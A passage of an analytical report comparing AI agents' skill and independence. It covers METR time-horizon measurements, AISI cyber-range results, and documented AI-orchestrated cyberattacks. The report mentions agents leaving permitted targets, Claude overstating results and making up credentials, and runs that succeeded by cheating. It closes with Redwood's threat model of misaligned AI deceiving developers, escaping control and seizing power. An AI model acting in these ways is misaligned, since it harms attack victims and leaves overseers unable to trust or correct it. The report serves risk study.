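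The people with AI intervened 1,131 times, each about once every eight and a half minutes. Almost half of the interventions told the agent what to do next. Some drew on experience, as when a participant noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate. Others needed only persistence. When one agent reported that it had run out of options, its user told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. Another user accepted a similar report and stopped. A novice or a simple program could have told that second agent to continue, so part of what looks like expert guidance may be easy to automate.

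False findings were still a problem. Expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings from people with AI, close to the 30% at Palo Alto Networks, although the rejections also included duplicates and claims that were not separate weaknesses. But the study's totals imply that reviewers also rejected about 19% of the findings from people without AI. The extra work for reviewers came mostly from the larger number of findings, 411 with AI compared with 139 without, rather than from the higher rejection rate.

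Skilled users were also poor at keeping the agent within its permitted targets. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI went outside them at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. The researchers also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Among those who used AI, 87% said they still had to intervene in its work. When asked to imagine a system that could do the whole job alone, 85% of all respondents said they would still keep a person involved, most often to control risk and enforce limits. The lapses among people using AI help explain this preference. An attacker has no permitted targets to respect, so this reason would not stop an attacker from letting the system work alone.

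## Tests of agents working without human help

The penetration-testing agent that kept returning to the same website needed a person to redirect it. The most widely cited measure of how much agents can do without such help is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR tests agents on self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. It then runs the agent six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs that succeeded by cheating. From the results, METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's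 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those percentages.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report on the model, relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures measure how hard a task is by how long it takes people, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

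Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours in late 2025, and by February 2026 METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

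The figures for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the tasks and few hard ones remained. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November update added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

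*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Difficulty therefore rose much less between three minutes and 30 than between 30 minutes and five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose more steadily with the logarithm of human time.

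### How often an agent needs checking

A longer horizon should mean that a person has to check the work less often. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a formula that lets us estimate how much less. He found that METR's early results fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, then:

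*chance of success = 2^(−t/h)*

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. Ord reasons that a task consists of many steps, and that failing any one of them could end the attempt.

On a task that would take a person eight hours, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds alone only 6% of the time, because its chance of success halves with every two hours of task length. Its chance of getting a single hour's work right is 71%. If a person checks the work every hour and sends the agent back to redo any hour that went wrong, the agent can finish the task with about 11 hours' worth of work on average, including the repeats. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has the same 71% chance of completing the whole task without help.

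Going from two hours to 16 takes three doublings, or about 11 months at the latest reported pace. In that time, the person would go from making eight checks to making one at the end, or none if a 71% chance of success is good enough.

So far we have assumed that the checker notices every failure. The table shows the chance that the finished eight-hour task is correct if the checker accepts all correct work but misses some mistakes, and the agent repeats each stretch until the checker accepts it.

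| Share of failures the checker catches | Two-hour horizon, eight checks | 16-hour horizon, one check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 71% |
| Half | 22% | 83% |
| 90% | 72% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The longer horizon makes a person who can't spot mistakes about 11 times as likely to end up with correct work. For someone who catches 90% of them, the chance rises by only a third. In this simple model, longer horizons mostly help the people who know least, as the thesis predicts. Experts still save time because they check once instead of eight times.

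### Where the formula fails

Agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, but the formula assumes that failures happen by chance on any attempt. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six runs on a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

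Checking helps less than the formula implies when failures cluster like this. A check adds nothing on tasks the agent always completes, and telling it to try again doesn't help on tasks it always fails. For those, the person has to supply whatever the agent is missing, which an expert might be able to do but a novice probably couldn't.

Ord has since corrected the model himself. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts another researcher's finding that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. The revised formula has an extra exponent, *k*:

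*chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)*

When *k* is 1, this is the original formula. For AI models, the best estimate of *k* is about 0.6. At that value, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes the eight-hour task 20% of the time instead of 6%, but completes a one-hour stretch only 63% of the time instead of 71%. Keeping each stretch at 71% would take a check about every 38 minutes, dividing the task into 13 stretches. The need for checking still falls steeply as the horizon grows, but an agent with a 16-hour horizon would need two stretches because its chance of completing the whole task unaided is now below 71%.

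GPT-5's results favor the revised formula. The original formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes from the model's 50% horizon, while the revised one predicts 21 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is 25 minutes.

A falling failure rate may partly reflect differences between tasks, because an agent that has got halfway through a task has probably been given one it can do. Agents also recover from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which introduced time horizons, attributes their growth to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, as well as better reasoning. An agent that repairs its own errors does part of the checker's job, and the repairs raise its measured horizon.

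None of these formulas is a good guide to very high reliability. Ord finds that his revised curve and one close to METR's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length an agent completes 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Nobody can yet tell from these data how long an agent could safely work alone on a project that one undetected mistake would ruin.

### Attacks on simulated networks

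AISI's cyber ranges test whether an agent can sustain an attack across many connected computers. The Last Ones, the first range a model completed, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

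The network was small and weakly defended. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A month later, it had completed Cooling Tower too and finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

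AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for the model to find, but AISI left no deliberate way into this one and followed many of the best practices for defending a network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help.

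| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

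The conditions favored the models in three ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get from them. There were no defenders to notice an intrusion and respond. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. The lack of defenders probably matters most for real attacks, because a security team would have a long time to find an agent that works for 15 hours without hiding.

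Twelve successes in a row show that the agent is reliable on this network. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20. But the agent attacked the same network in all 12 runs, and agents' failures cluster by task, so its success rate on a different network could be far lower. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

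Falling cost affects risk even after the success rate reaches 100%. At the median price, $10,000 buys about 60 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 23 by GPT-6 Astra, and nobody has to supervise them. An attacker with many possible targets could use these runs to look for the ones where the agent does well.

### Protein design with almost no human involvement

Agents working alone have also done well at designing proteins. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed small proteins meant to attach to particular target proteins, an early step in developing many drugs. The agents chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran specialized design software, and decided which candidates to submit. Anthropic's staff approved access requests, kept the computers running, and ordered the finished designs,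 but gave no scientific advice after the start. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. Mythos Preview's success rate was 26.7% and Opus 4.8's was 22.6% when they designed for all targets at once. Mythos Preview's rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Typical campaigns achieve 10% to 15%, although they pursue different mixes of targets. On one target from an earlier design competition, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the human participants' entries.

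"Minimal human involvement" describes the period after the agents started. Before that, Anthropic supplied a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens about protein design, a collection of papers and the specialized software. In the longer sessions, each agent could also use up to 12,500 hours of computing time on advanced chips. Much of the human expertise went into preparation. People can reuse a prompt, so expertise in a prompt limits the number of projects far less than an expert's time does. However, the campaign doesn't show how well an agent would have done with a one-sentence request from a novice.

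An agent could also fail often and still succeed at this task, because each agent submitted 30 designs per target and laboratory tests showed which ones worked. But all 90 designs for one bacterial protein failed, which would almost never happen if each design had a one in four chance of working. Mythos Preview also failed on a target where the generally weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't know why. More attempts by the same model might not have helped in these cases.

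Anthropic expects that experts would get better results by guiding the agent during the work, but it did not test this. In an earlier experiment, described in OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine laboratory procedure, and scientists carried them out and returned the data. The prompts were fixed, and nobody suggested ideas. GPT-5 made the procedure 79 times as efficient, but OpenAI found that the fixed prompts kept it looking for new ideas when it could have been refining the good ones. A scientist guiding GPT-5 could have told it when to start refining.

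### Whether independence is separate from skill

If independence were separate from skill, two models could do equally well with full human help but very differently alone. We can't test that directly because we lack scores for recent models working with human help. A rough substitute is to compare the tasks a model can sometimes do with those it can do every time.

A model can have the skill for many more tasks than it can do reliably without human help. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. On the other ten it solved, as with the cloning plans in *BenchBench-Cloning*, the model has the skill but still benefits from a user who can recognize a correct result.

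Skill and reliability can improve together despite this gap. In the analysis that Ord accepted, the exponent *k* stayed near 0.6 as models improved over several years. Nearly all the progress came from reducing the risk of failure by the same proportion at every point in a task. If *k* doesn't change, a model's 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two lengthen together. METR likewise finds very similar trends for the two horizons.

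The match is looser for individual models. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 50% longer than that of its predecessor, o3, but its 80% horizon was only 25% longer. Opus 4.5 had an impressive 50% horizon but an average 80% one, which puzzled Ord, though he warns that the data for any single model are noisy. Over several generations, models that can do longer tasks have also needed less checking, at least on tasks that a computer can score.

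In Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 94% to 100% on isolated network attacks and from 27% to 59% on whole attack workflows. A small gain in skill could explain the larger rise on workflows, without a separate gain in independence, because many steps have to go right in a row. If a workflow had 21 equally difficult steps, raising the success rate at each from 94% to 97.5% would raise the chance of completing all of them from 27% to 59%. The isolated tasks also could not have shown a much larger improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum score.

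Small gains in skill can make an agent much more independent, even if it gains no separate ability to work alone. This makes it hard to tell whether skill or independence added the risk. A supervisor could have corrected GPT-5.6 Sol's occasional failed steps, so the improvement helps most the people who could not have done that.

Scores on different kinds of benchmarks give a little more evidence about whether abilities rise together. The research group Epoch AI combines many of these scores into a single index, which would make little sense if they moved independently. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports similar overall scores for GPT-6 Astra (166) and Claude Fable 5.1 (164). GPT-6 Astra leads the field in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 scores higher in software engineering, 167 to 164. This is only indirect evidence about how well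 models work without human help, because the index doesn't compare a model's results with and without that help.

The clearest sign of a gap between skill and independence comes from work that a computer can't easily score. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though two of the six had the highest scores on its index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

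One explanation is that developers can train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Choosing a research direction is harder to train this way because success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. This kind of judgment is also a skill, but it can lag behind a model's other skills, and how far it lags depends on the type of work.

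The lag now seems small for hacking, and probably also for designing a protein that a laboratory will test within weeks. It was still large in Anthropic's exercises on long biological plans.

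## What records of real attackers show

Unlike the agents in AISI's tests, real attackers have to get past safeguards and defenders. They also have to choose victims and find a way to profit. Records of their attacks, which come mostly from AI developers and security companies, show how much of the work they handed over to AI and how skilled they were.

### How Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts

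*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest public study of this kind. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

The score adds the threat the person seems to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. The expected-harm formula multiplies its terms, but Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a case with one element missing would still count. For example, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent might produce a working attack tool by accident, or a criminal might build malware that nobody has yet seen in use. The drawback is that the score, which measures how much attention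 a case deserves, doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques in both periods, but people asked for less help with building malware and more with working inside networks they had already entered.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding the riskier accounts relative to the low-risk ones. That would be a big improvement in six months, but Anthropic did expand its detection of autonomous attacks early in the second period. The researchers also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so better records of one kind of activity could have changed the sample.

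An attacker's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of their risk score. Guru and colleagues had included a skill rating in the total, so they removed it before calculating the correlation. The correlation was 0.28, which means that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques a person used was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Using AI to move between computers inside a victim's network was a better sign of high risk. The 54 people who did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone. Part of that difference probably arises because the scoring gives such activities more weight.

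Skill may still affect how much damage an attacker can do, despite the low correlation. The score partly measures how much the model contributed, and skilled attackers who need little help will tend to score lower on that component, however harmful their attacks. The sample also includes only attackers Anthropic caught. If the most skilled attackers are the best at avoiding detection, the sample covers a narrower range of skill than exists, which usually weakens a correlation.

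Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. By orchestration, they mean how attackers set up AI to link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. Their main example is a state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. Unlike those accounts, it had scaffolding that let Claude carry out most of an operation by itself.

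This conclusion is plausible, but it rests heavily on one group. The researchers note that the ATT&CK catalog has no entries for orchestration, so they could not count how many of the other 831 accounts did something similar. They also found that people who used only the chat window had about the same risk scores as those who used Claude Code or connected their own software to the model. If handing work to an agent made people dangerous, we would expect the Claude Code users to score higher. However, 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, and many of those users may have supervised it closely, which could explain the similar scores.

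### Three campaigns and what people still decided

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group GTG-1002 using Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several per second.

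People chose the targets. They also approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

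The operators also had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that some security experts doubted the company's account. Even if the 80-90% estimate is right, it leaves out the skill that this well-resourced group put into building the system, which it used to multiply its own labor.

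A few months later, a much less skilled attacker broke into far more systems while giving AI less independence. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. Amazon's investigators think the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill and a financial motive. The attacker relied on weak passwords and other basic security lapses, and the investigators saw no sign that the campaign exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

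At least two commercial AI services wrote the attack plans and most of the tools. The attacker ran the tools and decided which victims to pursue and when to give up. The attacker often gave up, because they could not work out why an attempt had failed or adapt when a network differed from the plan. When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. Even so, the campaign captured complete sets of login credentials from several organizations and targeted their backups, which is often a step toward ransomware.

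Many novices in the laboratory trials also struggled to diagnose failures, but they had to complete the tasks they were given, whereas the FortiGate attacker could look for an easier target. With thousands of possible victims, an attacker can fail against most of them and still do a lot of damage. This is one reason lack of skill is less of a barrier in cybercrime than in biology.

In the second quarter of 2026, another attacker delegated more of the work to AI. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, AI agents helped the attacker plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. CyberInsider reports that the attacker supplied a prompt and written instructions, and that the agents dealt with errors without continuous human input. Google's analysts thought the speed of the attack and the agents' independence were more significant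 than the techniques, which already existed.

In September, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Two months later it had found one, which it described in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Without human approval, the system monitored newly released security fixes, identified the flaws they repaired, and attacked organizations that might not have installed them. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said it was the first case Google had identified in which AI automated every step from finding a flaw to breaking in.

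Someone still had to set up the system, connect it to several language models and pay for or steal access to them. People also seem to have chosen the kind of victim, since the stolen data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that Google inferred the operator's language from comments in the code and did not name a group. One comment called the system a "pilot," according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Google found the system on a server the operator had left exposed, so earlier systems like it may have gone undetected.

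Human work did not decline steadily across these campaigns. The FortiGate attacker did much more by hand than the espionage group had four months earlier, probably because the group had the skill to build an autonomous system and the FortiGate attacker did not. So in 2025, a person still needed considerable skill to make AI work independently.

### Scaffolding that anyone can download

That requirement has weakened because ready-made scaffolding is now public. Developers wrote several open-source agent frameworks for penetration testers, and criminals have started using them too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) names one, PentAGI, that reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build. Several of the operations Anthropic disrupted ran on public frameworks or modified versions of them.

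Other investigators have found the same thing. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using a framework called ARTEX since at least August against organizations in finance, government, defense, healthcare and energy. Markovic reports that both criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups are experimenting with such tools. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that an intruder used another framework to automate parts of an attack on the American aerospace sector.

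If anyone can download an agent that links the stages of an attack, orchestration will become less useful for telling dangerous attackers from ordinary ones. Guru and colleagues expect individual techniques to become less useful for this as more people use AI for them, and the same reasoning applies to scaffolding. RAND's second study, which used a general coding agent, also suggests this.

The public frameworks have weaknesses that a skilled operator might avoid. Google found that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity," leaving traces that make them easier to detect. They can find and exploit simple flaws, but AI also produces many attack programs that do not work. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Craig Costello,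 a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that government-backed groups still have an advantage in long, carefully targeted operations. He thinks AI mainly helps smaller criminal groups by lowering the cost of work that once required a specialist.

Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve. Their speed already makes defense harder, because a security fix protects an organization only once it is installed. In August, attackers hit hundreds of organizations that used the print management software PaperCut, four days after its flaws became public. The security company GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to build their tools. Riley reports that in one case they took full control of a network within minutes of first gaining access.

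### Whether attackers still need skill

In its September report, Anthropic says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It argues that AI has removed most of the advantage state-sponsored groups had in labor and tools. The cases it describes ran from December 2025 to August 2026.

| Who ran the operation | Scale | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets, including political organizations and media | Chose targets to suit a political aim and published stolen data |
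| A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Stole login tokens covering more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours | Set general goals, left nearly all of the work to agents |
| Chinese-speaking operators, including two university students | Targeted about 50 organizations | Developed the system, used its output and took part in some intrusions |
| A Russian operation with apparent state links | Targeted more than 20 organizations | Made each targeting decision and refined the automated workflows |

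These operations used similar methods, though the people running them differed. Each handled several victims at once and used AI for work that would previously have required a team. The hacktivist, for example, built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records and found a previously undocumented flaw that gave access to at least four websites.

But some of the people in the table already had relevant skills. The two students were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The Russian operators already had the methods and aims of a professional espionage service. Even the hacktivist knew enough to organize several agents and have them check each other's findings. The cases are strong evidence that AI's independence now lets one capable person do the work of many, but weaker evidence that the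 person needs no skill.

The FortiGate attacker and the man who breached 14 companies with mostly vague requests are better tests of how far AI can take someone with little skill. Both reached many victims, but the FortiGate attacker got almost nowhere when the simplest approach failed. The evidence suggests that attacking many weakly protected organizations no longer takes a skilled attacker, but that attacking a particular well-protected one often still does.

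Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, discovered a campaign that allows a rare comparison between an autonomous agent and the person who ran it. In May 2026, the attacker, a Chinese speaker who described himself as a security researcher, gave an initial task to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. Unit 42 found no further instructions. The agent chose which software to attack, and when one approach failed, it switched to another. It did in minutes what Unit 42 estimated would have taken a person hundreds of hours, but it did not get into any system.

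The same man's manual attacks did work. He stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The agent accidentally made his files public, which is how Unit 42 learned about the operation.

This is evidence that skilled people were still more effective than at least some agents in mid-2026. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the agent and the man attacked different software. Unit 42 also thought the agent had come close to succeeding, since only its targets' configuration stopped it. The man probably chose DeepSeek because it had few safeguards, so he may have given up some ability for a model that would cooperate. If so, safeguards on the strongest models still limit how much attackers can get AI to do on its own in practice, even when those models could do the work.

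The case also shows that a single developer may see little of an attack. The attacker had set up Claude Code but used it only to test connections, so Anthropic's records would have contained almost nothing about the campaign. OpenAI, however, had flagged and disabled an account it believes was linked to him. People who run freely downloadable models on their own computers leave no records with the developer. A study of banned accounts therefore misses many of the attackers who care most about avoiding safeguards.

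Investigators also tend to find careless attackers. Amazon, Google and Unit 42 all learned about the campaigns described here from servers that attackers had left open. A professional group is less likely to make that mistake, so unskilled attackers may be overrepresented in public cases. Anthropic's September report has a different selection bias, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which it describes as untypical.

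None of these records can show how well the same people would have done without AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that we can assume "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity." If he is right, investigators no longer have an unaided group for comparison. The records may also understate what is now possible, because apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, nobody in Anthropic's September report used its Mythos or Fable models, which are more capable than those the attackers used.

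### Biological misuse looks different

The same Anthropic report includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The scientists used Claude to plan studies, analyze data, design molecules on a computer, and write grant applications and progress reports.

The amount of help varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The model did some of the scientists' planning, but they still needed a laboratory and people able to work in it.

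In the hacking cases, AI carried out the attack and people chose the targets. In the biology cases, trained people did the practical work themselves and used AI for planning and paperwork. This matches the gap between computer-based and laboratory work in the trials.

These five cases include no novices, but that is only weak evidence that novices pose little danger. Anthropic designed its biological safeguards mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so the safeguards should block many of them early. Anthropic also chose the cases partly to show how hard it is to tell legitimate research from dangerous work, and a novice who openly asks for a weapon would not show that. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not treat the five cases as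 evidence of an imminent biological threat.

### Cheaper attacks and worse attacks

Anthropic also cautions against treating an attack's autonomy as a measure of its severity. Several of the most serious breaches in the September report came from operations where a person directed every step. Anthropic argues that autonomy reduces the skill and labor each attack requires but leaves the likely payoff largely unchanged, so victims that were not worth the effort become worth attacking.

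By making attacks cheaper, automation can produce far more of them without a matching increase in harm. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 and succeeds 10% of the time. A criminal will attack only if success would bring in more than $10,000. If automation cuts the cost to $100, any victim worth more than $1,000 becomes profitable. Suppose also that the original victims were worth $30,000 on average, and that for every one of them there are ten newly profitable victims worth $3,000 each. The number of attacks rises elevenfold, but total losses only double, assuming victims lose what the criminal gains.

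In the expected-harm formula, cheaper attacks increase the number of attempts but not the damage from each success. Anthropic's regulatory definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident, so thousands of small thefts could cost more than $1 billion in total without any of them meeting the definition.

AI may also make more demanding attacks easier. Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew about them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Finding such flaws has usually taken a lot of expertise. The count does not show how many flaws attackers found with AI, and better detection could also have raised it. But Anthropic reports that the Chinese-speaking operators in the table ran an automated search that produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month, so AI could plausibly account for some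 of the increase.

A simple attack can also do a lot of damage if many other organizations depend on the victim. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and used its access to take data from about 200 of the provider's customers. At an energy company, members of the same network claimed they could control the electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Neither case required a new kind of attack. The danger came from how many people relied on the target, and choosing targets is one of the decisions that human attackers have mostly kept for themselves rather than leaving to AI.

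## Accidents and misconduct when nobody is checking

In all of those cases, a person wanted the harm. An AI agent can also cause harm that nobody wanted, which the formula for deliberate attacks leaves out. A rough equivalent for accidents counts tasks instead of people:

*expected harm per year = tasks given to agents × share in which an agent does something harmful × share that nobody stops in time × average damage*

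The second term depends on the model's disposition, meaning whether it tends to finish a task in an acceptable or an unacceptable way when it could do either. The third depends on supervision, and the last depends mostly on the model's skill and what it has access to.

### Why more capable models are riskier

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, worries mainly about severe misalignment, in which a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them.

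Greater capability raises the risk in three ways. First, severe misalignment becomes more likely. Redwood expects more capable models to do more of their reasoning in forms that people cannot read, and to learn more from trial and error on long tasks, which could reward bad behavior. Second, people use capable models more, give them more access and check their work less. Third, these models can do more damage by sabotaging their assigned work, escaping their developer's control or, at the extreme, seizing power after they escape.

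The first reason is about disposition, which is separate from skill and independence, although the same training can change all three. The second is about reduced guidance, and the third is about skill. Skill also leads to reduced guidance, since companies supervise today's models partly because the models are not yet good enough to leave alone.

Redwood guesses that AI able to triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover, if its developer did nothing specific about hidden misalignment. The figure rises to about 5% for AI that made the research ten times faster, and to 25% for AI that fully automated it. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain. The twentyfold jump between the first two reflects its view that all three causes grow together. Redwood also expects severe misalignment to become plausible well before most of the risk arrives,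 because a misaligned model still needs the ability and the access to do great harm.

A better disposition may not offset the other two causes. Anthropic said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model up to that point. Yet according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings, the model also posed the greatest alignment risk. It could do more harm when it misbehaved, its methods were harder for people to follow, and its users had good reason to supervise it less.

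Suppose a company gives an older model 10,000 tasks a month. The model does something harmful in 5% of them, and checks stop nine out of ten of those actions, leaving 50. The company then gives a newer model a million tasks a month. This model does something harmful in 0.5% of them, but checks stop only half of those actions, leaving 2,500. That is 50 times as many harmful actions getting past the checks, before counting any increase in the damage from each.

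### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how supervision changes in ordinary use. The researchers examined single actions across many kinds of product, using requests from customers who connect their own software to Claude. They could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, which is one product.

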